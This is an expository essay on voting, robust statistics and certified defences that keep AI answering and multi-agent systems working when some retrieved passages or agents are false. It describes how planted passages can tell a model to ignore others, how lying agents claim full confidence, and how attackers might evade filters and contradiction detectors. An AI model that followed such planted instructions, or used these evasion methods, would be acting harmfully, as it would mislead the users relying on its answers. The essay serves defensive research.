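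Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

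If traitors cannot forge signatures, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander, so the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. To decide by a majority vote of their own observations, the loyal generals must still outnumber the traitors, which takes at least 2f + 1 generals if f are traitors.

The generals' problem is about agreement, which is easier to define than truth. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a battle plan, but on a factual question one of the two answers is wrong even if the honest sources are evenly divided.

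### One reader and many documents

A system that answers questions from documents has an easier task than the generals. The 3f + 1 bound arises because several loyal participants must reach the same decision while a traitor tells each of them something different. A single trusted reader doesn't have to agree with anyone and sees only one version of each document. If all the genuine documents give the right answer, they only have to outnumber the false ones. With n documents, f of them false, this means n − f > f, or n ≥ 2f + 1. Three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, but a reader can tolerate one false document out of three, or four out of ten.

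The same number appears when the reports are measurements. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) describe a standard filter that drops the f highest and f lowest values a participant receives, so it needs at least 2f + 1 values to have any left. If at most f values are false, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest ones. For instance, a false value above every honest one would be among the f highest, so the filter would drop it.

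These guarantees carry over poorly to the open web. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. On the web, one attacker can publish 20 pages under 20 names, so limiting the number of liars doesn't limit the number of false pages. The search system may also leave out the honest pages. Silence is hard to interpret too. Hardly any page says that glue doesn't belong on pizza, so software that counts pages will find few objections to the idea.

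Honest sources make mistakes too. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to committees of AI systems that approve actions, such as giving a program more access to a company's servers. A committee member may follow every rule of the voting procedure and still approve something it should have rejected. Their conditions use four quantities besides the committee's size, N:

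- f is the largest number of members that may lie.
- e is the largest number of honest members that will endorse the same false claim.
- u is the largest number of honest members that will fail to support a true claim, because they are mistaken, silent or unclear.
- q is the number of endorsements a claim needs for acceptance.

A false claim can receive at most f + e endorsements, so the threshold q must be greater than f + e. A true claim is guaranteed only N − f − u endorsements, so q can be no greater than N − f − u. A threshold can meet both conditions only if N > 2f + e + u. With one liar, two honest members who endorse the false claim and two who fail to support the true one, the committee needs seven members and a threshold of four. He and Yu also require N > 3f + 2u, to prevent liars from helping to pass two conflicting decisions, but a single reader who takes one statement from each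 source can ignore that condition.

When e and u are zero, the formula for a single reader reduces to 2f + 1. In the ulcer debate, e covered most of the profession, and no threshold would have accepted the true claim while rejecting the false one. The values of e and u are also hard to know in advance. He and Yu propose estimating them on tasks with known answers, and doing so again whenever a model, search source or tool changes.

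The 2f + 1 condition also depends on the reader counting correctly. Schuster and colleagues found that a language model can treat a table repeated by one user almost like support from a second user. Software that gets an answer from each passage separately and then counts the answers avoids this problem, but it still relies on a model to interpret each passage.

### The mean, the median and a true outlier

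Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The five readings 10, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 1000 have a mean of 208.04 and a median, or middle value, of 10.1. If the last reading were a million, the mean would rise to about 200,000 and the median would stay at 10.1. One bad value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five here and approaches zero in large samples. Liars would have to control three of the five readings to do the same to the median. The median's breakdown point in large samples is one half, the same limit as for a majority vote.

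A high breakdown point only rules out an unlimited error, and on a scale from 0 to 100 a limited error can be enough to change the winner. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) had language models score ten answers to an exam question on five criteria. They combined the scores with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' lists of scores. Dishonest evaluators gave a planted answer full marks and every other answer zero. With eight honest evaluators, a correct answer won when there were up to six dishonest ones, but the planted answer won when there were seven. Jo and Park put seven beyond the method's limit. The honest evaluators were still a majority of the 15, but their scores were scattered, while the dishonest scores were identical.

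Now suppose the true value is 1000. Perhaps four of the instruments cannot display anything much above 10, and only the fifth has a wide enough range. The median is still 10.1, so using it discards the one correct reading, just as it would discard a forged one. A better formula for combining the five numbers would not help, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

### Two worlds with the same reports

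This point applies to every method of counting. Suppose ten sources answer a question, and seven say X while three say Y. At least two different situations could produce these reports:

- X is true. Seven honest sources report it, and three false reports say Y.
- Y is true. Three honest sources report it, and seven false reports say X.

A rule that uses only the reports receives the same input in both worlds, so it must treat them alike. If it answers X or Y, it is wrong in the world where the other answer is true, and if it abstains, it gives the right answer in neither. A rule that chooses at random, answering X with probability r and Y otherwise, is wrong with probability 1 − r where X is true and r where Y is true, and at least one of these is one half or more. Any rule that reliably prevents a hijack in the X world therefore guarantees a suppression in the Y world.

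The argument doesn't depend on the exact split. It works equally well for 99 reports against one, as long as X could be either true or false given those reports. The 2f + 1 guarantee rules out the possibility that X is false by assuming that at most three of the ten reports can be false. The guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption, which the ten reports cannot confirm.

Probabilities weaken this conclusion but do not overturn it. If the X world occurs nine times as often as the Y world, a system that follows the majority will be right in 90 percent of such cases, and no other rule based on the reports alone can do better. But the system will be wrong every time the minority is correct, so all of its errors will be suppressions.

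He and Yu prove a general version of this argument for any rule that relies on who voted and how, even when every vote has a valid signature. If nothing limits the errors of honest participants, any such rule is certain to accept a false claim in some circumstances. They conclude that guaranteeing correctness also requires at least one of the following: a procedure that settles whether a claim is valid, a trusted verifier, a limit on how many honest participants will endorse the same false claim, or evidence with an independent justification.

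An older theorem helps to show where such information can enter. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that meets a few mild conditions. The main ones are that the rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and uses nothing except each voter's preference. A system that sometimes lets the minority win has to give up at least one of these:

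- It can treat sources differently. If the seven reports of X all copy one press release, they may deserve the weight of a single report, and a source with a good track record may deserve more weight than one with a bad record.
- It can treat the answers differently. The reader may already have good reason to doubt X, or the reports of Y may come with a calculation or a test result that the reader can check.
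- It can ask sources for more than an answer. For example, each source could also predict what the others will say.

Extra information helps only if it would probably differ between the two worlds. If an attacker can fake it, the worlds look alike again. Anyone can put a government agency's name on a false report, so the name alone adds nothing. A valid proof does help, because it is valid whoever sends it and an attacker cannot produce one for a false claim.

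### A short list and a few trusted facts

A system that cannot tell which of two answers is correct can still return a list containing both, such as "X or Y". Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) develop this idea, known as list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that an unknown share α of the data is good and that the rest may be anything, including values an adversary has chosen to mislead. If α is one half, the bad data could be a shifted copy of the good data, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which half was real. The method therefore returns several estimates and guarantees that at least one is accurate.

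For a question with distinct answers, a simple count can produce the list. If at least a share α of the sources give the true answer, the system lists every answer with at least that much support. At most 1/α answers can qualify. With α = 0.3, the list has at most three entries, and in the example above it contains X and Y. A lone dissenter among ten sources is much harder to include because its share is only 0.1. A list that includes its answer must also include every other answer that even one source gives, so an attacker could get an answer onto the list with a single page.

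Estimating an average is harder, because false values can lie close to true ones. Charikar and colleagues use the fact that false data resembling the good data can shift an estimate only slightly. An adversary who wants to shift it further has to add data that form a separate cluster, which gets its own entry on the list. The possible error still grows as α, the share of good data, shrinks. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is proportional to σ/√α, where σ limits the spread of the good data, so it doubles when α falls from 0.4 to 0.1. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods could produce only a low-accuracy list, and that an answer selected from such a list is also inaccurate.

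A small amount of verified data can identify the right answer in a list of candidates, which Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. They expect that on the order of log(m) verified data points can distinguish among m candidates, so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number of checks. If k verified points would be enough to find the answer, a system with none can produce a list by drawing many groups of k points from the untrusted data and computing a candidate from each. When a fraction α of the data is good, about (1/α)^k groups should include one that is entirely good. With α = 0.3, two random points are both good about 9 percent of the time, so the system needs roughly 11 pairs.

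To choose between X and Y, the reader needs a verified observation that is likely under one and unlikely under the other. The Austrian ulcer trial provided one. If acid alone caused ulcers, adding antibiotics to an acid-reducing drug should have made little difference, but far fewer of the patients who took antibiotics relapsed. That trial did more to distinguish the two theories than any number of papers repeating the accepted view could have.

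### Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Since 2025, several research teams have applied these ideas to groups of language-model agents that exchange messages and revise their answers. Agents can send different messages to different receivers, so the generals' problem applies to them more directly than to a single model reading a stack of documents.

AI agents often fail to agree even when there are no attackers among them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. The agents were Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, in groups of four, eight or 16. Of 600 runs without an attacker, only 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent.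 Larger groups did worse, and so did groups of the larger model when their instructions mentioned that attackers might be present. When the researchers added one to four attackers to eight honest agents, the group usually ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid number.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. In theory, a suitable procedure lets 15 honest participants tolerate up to seven attackers, but with only two, the agents often failed to agree. They agreed much more often when software removed extreme numbers before the agents received them. In one test, the filter removed the six highest and six lowest values, and the researchers ran the game ten times each with zero, two and four attackers. Unfiltered groups agreed in 60, 30 and 20 percent of the runs, respectively, while filtered groups agreed in all of them.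 However, these attackers pushed toward the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed within the honest range could evade the filter. The game also had no correct number, so it could not test whether a group would outvote an agent that was right.

On factual questions, a group can agree and still be wrong. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters confidently agreed on false claims, and that how the agents were connected did little to predict the group's final position.

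*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that appears to far exceed the classical limits. A group of seven agents could answer every question correctly when six were "malicious", using a method that weighted each agent's answer by its confidence. The malicious agents were weaker models that weren't trying to deceive anyone, and the researchers had picked ten questions per task on which strong and weak models performed very differently. The version with perfect scores also used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, trained on answers already marked right or wrong. The probe provides the kind of further information that the two-worlds argument requires, but a search system cannot inspect the mind of whoever wrote a web page.

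A simpler version of the method asks each agent to state its own confidence. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker that lied by always claiming full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0 percent before the agents communicated to 14.3 percent afterwards.

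Lee and colleagues had each agent score the answers it received rather than rely on stated confidence. The agent discarded up to three answers that it rated below its own, then reconsidered its own answer. With this method, accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 69.5 percent. In a similar group of small open models, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 55.7 to 62.1 percent, so the agents could also benefit from each other.

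The researchers also tested four honest agents based on GPT-5.6-Sol against three attackers on problems from a mathematics competition. Before communicating, the honest agents solved every problem. Afterwards they were right on 10 percent of the problems when the group relied on stated confidence, and on 93 percent when each agent judged the answers itself. Communication only gave the attackers a chance to change the honest agents' minds. A plain vote on the initial answers would have been right every time, because four correct agents outnumber three attackers, which is exactly the 2f + 1 condition.

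Judging answers helps most when the majority is wrong and the reader is competent enough to notice. But this filter against hijacks can also cause suppression. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain stuck in its error.

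## Reading documents separately, then voting

In the basic RAG design, the model reads all the passages in a single prompt and writes one answer, so there are no separate answers for software to count. Since 2024, several research teams have built systems that process the passages separately and combine the results by a fixed rule. Some of these systems offer certified robustness, a proof that an attacker who controls no more than a stated number of passages cannot push answer quality below a stated level.

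### Why a single prompt is fragile

When a system joins ten passages into one prompt, nothing limits how much any one of them can affect the answer. An attacker who plants a passage can use it to repeat a claim, dismiss the other passages as out of date, or tell the model to ignore them. To strengthen the attack in their tests, Xiang and colleagues repeated the false content up to ten times within one passage. Schuster and colleagues' experiments with duplicate tables suggest why repetition would work.

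Now suppose the model answers the question ten times, each time with only one of the passages. The false passage can corrupt only one answer, because the other nine prompts don't contain it. Repeating the claim inside the passage doesn't help the attacker, since the passage still produces only one answer. The attacker's influence now depends on how many passages they control, and a rule for combining the answers can tolerate a certain number of false ones.

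### How RobustRAG combines the answers

Xiang and colleagues turned this idea into a defense called RobustRAG. It first divides the k retrieved passages into groups of neighbors in the search ranking, and the model answers separately from each group. If six passages are divided into groups of two, one false passage can corrupt one of the three answers. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer answers to outvote a corrupted one. Putting all k passages in a single group gives the ordinary undefended design. By default, each passage forms its own group.

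The model then answers the question from each group, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. The number of groups that produce an actual answer is n.

These answers are hard to count directly, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts once per answer, however often it appears there. The software keeps every keyword that appears in at least μ answers, where

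μ = min(αn, β)

The developer chooses α, which sets the threshold as a fraction of the answers, and β, which caps it. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, ten answers give a threshold of 3. Five answers give 1.5, so a keyword must appear in at least two. Without the αn term, the filter could delete every keyword when only a few passages are relevant. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, not the passages.

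The filter produces a short list, as in list-decodable learning, rather than picking the majority answer. If seven answers name Everest and three name K2, both names pass a threshold of 3, and the model receives them in alphabetical order with no counts. It then has to choose between them using what it learned in training.

Keywords lose a lot of information when the answer is a whole paragraph, so Xiang and colleagues also built a version that combines the model's predictions token by token. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. This version computes those probabilities separately for each passage, adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. It then adds that token to the partial answer in every prompt and repeats the process.

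A probability can't exceed 1, so one false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. Suppose two accurate passages give "Everest" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and give "Fuji" 0.05 each. The totals are 1.7 and 0.1. A false passage that gives "Fuji" a probability of 1 raises its total only to 1.1, so "Everest" still has the highest total.

For long texts, the leading token must also beat the second by more than a set margin. If it doesn't, the model falls back on its parametric knowledge, which Xiang and colleagues otherwise set aside, and uses the token it would have predicted without any passages. A planted passage cannot affect that token.

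### The certificate for a simple vote

The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question, where each passage votes for one of the listed options. Call the passages that the attacker doesn't control benign, and suppose the attacker controls at most k' others. Among the benign passages, the winning option has a votes and the runner-up has b. The false passages can add at most k' votes to the runner-up, and they can't take any votes away from the winner. The winner therefore stays ahead whenever

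a − b > k'

Suppose a system retrieves nine passages and an attacker controls two, so k' = 2. The other seven produce five votes for one answer and two for another, a lead of 3. Even if both of the attacker's passages add votes for the runner-up, the result is 5 to 4, so the vote is certified. If one of the five winning votes were "I don't know" instead, the count without the attacker's passages would be 4 to 2. The attacker's two votes could then produce a tie, so the vote would not be certified. An actual attack might still fail, but the proof would no longer rule out its success.

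The calculation assumes that planted passages push the lowest-ranked benign ones out of the search results and leave the others unchanged. An attacker who can edit existing pages is more dangerous, because each edit can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The original lead then has to exceed 2k'.

A live system can't identify which votes are benign, but it can apply a similar test to the votes it receives. If the winner leads by more than k', it would still lead after losing k' false votes, so it also has the most votes from benign passages. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers count a question toward certified accuracy only if the certified answer also matches an answer key.

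Certifying the keyword version takes more work. Suppose there are three passages, one of them false, and a threshold of 2. A keyword in both honest answers always survives, and a keyword in neither, such as "Fuji", never does, because the attacker can supply only one of the two appearances it needs. A keyword in exactly one honest answer survives if the attacker repeats it. The certification program runs the model on every possible combination of these uncertain keywords and certifies the question only if the answer is right every time. With more than 15 uncertain keywords, there are too many combinations to check, so the program stops without certifying the question.

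### What the guarantee covers in practice

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events. Each question came with ten Google results, and an attacker could control one of those passages. With the keyword method and Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG answered 71 percent of the questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy was 38 percent, meaning that on 38 questions nothing the attacker put in that passage could have made the answer wrong. Ordinary RAG had a certified accuracy of zero. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which allows a simple vote, RobustRAG reached 81 percent accuracy without an attack and a certified accuracy of 71 percent.

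The attacks the researchers ran did much less damage than the worst case. RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90 percent to about 10 percent, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on the short-answer questions was 72 percent under both kinds of attack. The model's accuracy against the best possible attack must therefore lie between 38 and 72 percent. The range is wide because the certificate covers attacks that nobody has devised yet.

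A shortage of correct passages probably also keeps certified accuracy low. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that only 26 percent of the passages retrieved for the same 100 questions contained the correct answer word for word. With between two and three such passages in ten, the correct answer rarely has a wide lead in the vote.

Separate reading is also less suited to questions that require combining passages. If one passage names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, neither alone is enough to tell where the company's founder was born. Xiang and colleagues didn't test such questions, but suggest splitting them into simpler ones. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer.

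### ReliabilityRAG: the largest consistent set

Shen and colleagues use separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. The model first answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that lead to "I don't know". A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two passages whose answers probably conflict, then looks for the largest set of passages with no lines between them (a maximum independent set). The main model reads the full text of the passages in that set and writes the final answer.

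In an example from their conference slides, Shen and colleagues ask for the best-selling smartphone in the United States in 2023. Two passages lead to the answer "iPhone 14", a third to "iPhone", and two planted ones to "fakePhone". The first three answers are worded differently but compatible, so they form the largest consistent set, and the system discards the two planted passages.

When two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. For example, if the passages ranked first and fourth contradict those ranked second and third, it keeps the first and fourth. Rank only breaks ties, so the system still chooses two consistent passages at the bottom of the results over a lone passage at the top.

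Shen and colleagues treat rank as a sign of reliability because search companies have spent decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank. Each view is reasonable for some questions. Reaching the top for "best-selling sedan" means beating many established pages, but Germain's hot-dog ranking had almost no competition. The experiments don't settle how reliable rank is, because Shen and colleagues reordered the Google results with a separate model that judges relevance, and then placed the false passages at chosen positions. They tested what happens if high positions are hard to capture, without measuring how hard capturing them is.

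#### The guarantee and the contradiction detector

The proof is short if the detector makes no mistakes and benign passages never contradict one another. The k − k' benign passages form a consistent set. A false passage contradicts all of them, so any consistent set that includes one contains only false passages and has at most k' members. The benign set is larger whenever fewer than half of the passages are false, which is the 2f + 1 condition again.

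Real detectors make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues also prove a version that allows for two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the detector reports a contradiction between two benign answers, and in a miss, it overlooks a contradiction between a benign answer and a false one. If at most a fifth of the passages are false and both error rates are low enough, the chance that a false passage enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

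The theorem requires a false-alarm rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of benign passages. That is about 6 percent for eight passages but only 0.6 percent for 80, so a detector that is good enough for a short list may fail the condition for a long one. The theorem also applies only when k is large enough, so the researchers simulated smaller cases. With ten passages, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 20 or 40 percent, false passages almost never entered the largest consistent set until there were more than about three.

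The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful when someone is trying to cause them. If nine honest answers are nearly identical, a false answer worded to get past the detector once will probably get past it nine times. Shen and colleagues tried an attack that exploited a weakness of the detector. In a version of the system for longer lists, the attack raised from 61.4 to 72.4 percent the share of questions on which the system selected a top-ranked false passage. Accuracy didn't fall, because the wording that evaded the detector also made the false answer less persuasive, but a better attack may not have that drawback.

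In another test, Shen and colleagues reversed each of the detector's decisions with a fixed probability. At 10 percent, accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B under attack was 65 to 67 percent, depending on the position of the false passage. At 50 percent, it was still 51 to 55 percent, compared with 49 percent or less for ordinary RAG when the false passage was first or last. They take this as a sign that the defence degrades gracefully. But a detector whose decisions are reversed half the time is no better than chance, so the remaining benefit must come from something else. Perhaps keeping a random part of the list often leaves out a single false passage.

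#### Results

The table gives scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contains false claims. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and another model scored the biographies out of 100.

| System | RealtimeQA, no attack | False passage first | False passage tenth | Biographies, no attack | False passage first | False passage tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
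| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and it performed best in every attacked case. The difference was largest for biographies, which RobustRAG had to write from keywords. RobustRAG's biographies scored lower without an attack than the undefended system's did under attack, so for this task the defence lowered scores more than the false claims did.

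ReliabilityRAG was also more accurate when several passages were malicious. With four malicious passages out of ten, its accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52 percent, compared with about 26 percent for RobustRAG. For this test, Shen and colleagues replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a paraphrase of one that had it, so the other six passages all supported the correct answer, which is rare in real searches.

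Finding the largest consistent set is slow for long lists, so for 50 passages the system draws 20 random pairs, giving more weight to highly ranked passages. It answers from each pair, then looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. If false passages have a tenth of the total weight, a pair has a 0.9² = 0.81 probability of containing none of them, and the probability that at least half of the 20 pairs contain none is at least 97.9 percent. In the experiments, each passage had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked just above it. If the system draws from all 50, the top passage then appears in at least one pair about 99 percent of the time, and the fiftieth only about 2 percent of the time. Drawing the fiftieth passage so rarely helps if it is an attacker's, but hurts if it is the only correct one.

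### PRA-RAG: a majority of subsets

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead of generating a separate answer for each passage. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In the paper's main setting, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It joins each subset's three embeddings into one longer list, which marks a point in a space with many dimensions.

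The system then looks for the densest part of this space. For each of the 56 points, it finds the radius of the smallest ball centered there that covers more than half of the points, and it picks the point with the smallest radius. It then averages the embeddings of the three passages behind that point, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and gives the average to the language model in place of the original text. Commercial models don't accept embeddings as input, so an open model first turns the average back into words for them.

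The method depends on most subsets being free of false passages. With one false passage among the eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. With two, only 20 are, which is less than half, even though six of the eight passages are accurate. A simple vote among eight passages could still produce the right answer with three false ones if the other five all gave that answer.

The guarantee limits how far the false passages can move the final average, measured as an angle. It doesn't directly show whether the answer is right, and the limits are loose. For Mistral-7B under attack, they averaged between 1.21 and 1.55 radians, or about 69 to 89 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity on the usual measure, so the proof doesn't rule out an attacker replacing nearly all of the content. To show that the chosen subset is clean, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that subsets with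 a false passage lie clearly apart from most of the clean ones.

The experimental results are stronger than the proof. The table shows Tan and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B when one passage in eight is false. The questions come from two datasets: Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one passage. Attack success is the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

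| System | Natural Questions, accuracy | Attack success | HotpotQA, accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG was the best at blocking the attacker's answer, but RobustRAG answered correctly more often, by 19 percentage points on HotpotQA. Attack success alone is a poor measure of a defence, because a system can score perfectly by replacing the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. PRA-RAG was faster in this setting, taking about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

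In a further test with 20 passages, four of them false, attacks never succeeded more than 3 percent of the time. Only 560 of the 1,140 possible subsets of three were clean, and only 28 percent of the subsets of five. Since most subsets contained a false passage, the majority condition can't explain why the defense worked. More likely, the planted texts were easy to tell apart from the honest ones. Tan and colleagues' plots show that subsets with a false passage had noticeably different embeddings. An attacker who imitated honest pages more closely might do better, since changing one date or name in a real page may barely alter its embedding.

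### When correct passages are plentiful

The number of correct passages affects how often an attack succeeds, even without a special defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets, then expanded the databases with more texts that contained the correct answers. The system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five passages per question. On Natural Questions, one widely studied attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with the original database, 11 percent with a moderate number of added texts and 3 percent with a large number.

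Much of this protection came from the search step. The benchmark scores how accurately a search finds the planted passages, and for this attack the score fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19 as correct passages displaced false ones from the top five. In a separate test on the enlarged databases, retrieving more passages returned more false ones, but most attacks didn't become more effective. The correct passages therefore also helped after retrieval.

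One attack, designed to make each planted passage as persuasive as possible, remained more effective. On MS MARCO, another set of search queries, its success rate fell from 96 to 66 and then to 44 percent. Adding correct material is therefore a useful but incomplete defence.

With the original Natural Questions database, RobustRAG only halved the success rate of the widely studied attack, from 62 to 31 percent. Xiang and colleagues reported much better results, but under different conditions. Under the usual definition of the retrieval score, 0.96 means that planted passages filled nearly all of the five places, and RobustRAG gives no guarantee against a majority of false passages. TrustRAG, which also looks for suspicious similarities between passages and consults the model's own knowledge, cut the attack's success rate to 5 percent. The improvement came from information outside the vote,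 as the two-worlds argument would suggest.

A search system can also miss a correct dissenting source when the database contains many pages that support the consensus. If the system retrieves five passages and hundreds of pages attribute ulcers to stomach acid, the only page about bacteria may never reach the model, and no method of combining the answers can then recover it.

### What happens to a lone correct passage

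Suppose the search does find the dissenting page, and ten passages each produce an answer. Nine repeat an honest mistake and one is right. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, RobustRAG's threshold is min(0.3 × 10, 3) = 3. The correct keyword appears in only one answer, so the filter deletes it. With α = 0.2, the value in the main short-answer experiments, the threshold is 2 and the keyword is still deleted. The model then writes its final answer from a list of keywords that doesn't include the correct one. In an ordinary RAG system, the model would at least have had the lone passage in its context, along with any data or argument in it.

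A keyword that appears in a single answer survives only if no more than three passages produce answers when α = 0.3, or no more than five when α = 0.2. A lone false keyword survives under the same conditions.

The other two systems have the same weakness. ReliabilityRAG keeps the nine passages that agree and discards the tenth, even if the tenth ranks first. If a lone correct passage among eight had an embedding as distinctive as a lone false one's, PRA-RAG would treat it the same way, because 35 of the 56 subsets leave it out.

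The certificate for a simple vote protects mistakes too. If benign passages favor a misconception by 5 to 2, neither two attackers nor two more correct sources can change the answer. Xiang and colleagues' requirement that "useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones" doesn't deal with this case. They divide passages into useful, noisy and malicious, and an honest passage that gives a wrong answer, like the papers from the 1960s and 1970s that blamed acid for ulcers, doesn't fit any of these categories.

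All the attack experiments on these systems planted false passages, so they measured how often a false passage hijacks the answer, not how often voting suppresses a correct one. Accuracy without an attack gives a hint about suppression. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, RobustRAG's keyword method lowered that accuracy on RealtimeQA from 65.4 to 56.4 percent, and they note that higher thresholds delete more keywords from benign passages. Some of the lost answers probably came from questions that only one passage answered correctly, but the published figures don't show how many.

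A strict threshold is likely to do the most harm with recent events, when only one source may have the new fact. It suits a shopping assistant that gets many similar reviews and has to resist paid placements better than it suits a news assistant. Either assistant could keep a rejected answer for further checking instead of deleting it, since a low count shows only that few passages support the answer.

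Reading passages separately doesn't make them independent. If five newspapers carry the same news agency report, that report gets five votes. The certificate holds for up to k' false passages, regardless of how many people wrote them, so a developer needs some idea of how many passages share an origin to choose a sensible k'.

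## How much a second report adds when sources share an origin

Newspapers that carry the same news agency report share an evidence root, which is the original observation, study or report from which one or more passages derive. A majority may therefore be one source repeated, in which case a lone dissenting source contradicts only one other source.

If three reports support A, one supports B, and each has an accuracy of 0.7, the odds rule gives A a probability of about 0.845 when all four are independent. That probability falls to 0.5 when the three reports for A are copies of one report.

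Many real cases fall in between. Suppose the agency is right 80 percent of the time, and each newspaper independently garbles the agency's answer one time in six. Each newspaper is then right with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. The probability that all three print A is

- 0.8 × (5/6)³ + 0.2 × (1/6)³ = 0.464 if A is true
- 0.2 × (5/6)³ + 0.8 × (1/6)³ = 0.119 if B is true

The three newspapers multiply the odds of A by about 3.9, compared with 2.3 for one newspaper and 12.7 for three independent ones. If one independent source dissents, the probability of A is 0.62. A thousand newspapers in agreement would raise it only to 0.63, because the agency could still be wrong even if we knew for certain what it reported.

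### Reports that add nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives this problem a general form. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara applies the idea to evidence and calls a new report Z an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the true answer and R is the set of reports the reader already has. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. A translation or a reworded argument can meet this definition as easily as an exact copy. Whether a report meets it also depends on what the reader already has. A newspaper's version of the agency report adds nothing for someone who has the agency's own text, but it may be valuable to someone who has neither.

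A second result limits what all the descendants of one root can contain. If E is the root and Y is any collection of reports produced solely from it, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its cause. Summaries of one document therefore cannot, even together, contain more information about the events it describes than the document itself does. But one summary may miss half of what the document contains, and a second may recover some of it.

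The word "solely" is a strict condition when a language model paraphrases a page, because the model may correct a date using knowledge from its training, adding information that the page lacked. Bara therefore treats the model's training as a possible evidence root of its own.

### Why the text cannot settle the matter

Bara also proves that it is not always possible to tell from the reports alone whether they are copies. Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand, and two reports with accuracy p both say A. If the second is a copy, the probability of A is p. If it is independent, the probability is p²/(p² + (1−p)²). With p = 0.7, the probability is 0.700 if the second report is a copy and 0.845 if it is independent.

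As in the two-worlds argument, a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases. The correct values are about 0.145 apart, so the answer must be wrong by at least half that, about 0.072, in one of the cases. Choosing the answer at random does not lower this limit on the expected error. With three reports against one, the correct values are 0.5 and 0.845, and the unavoidable error rises to about 0.17.

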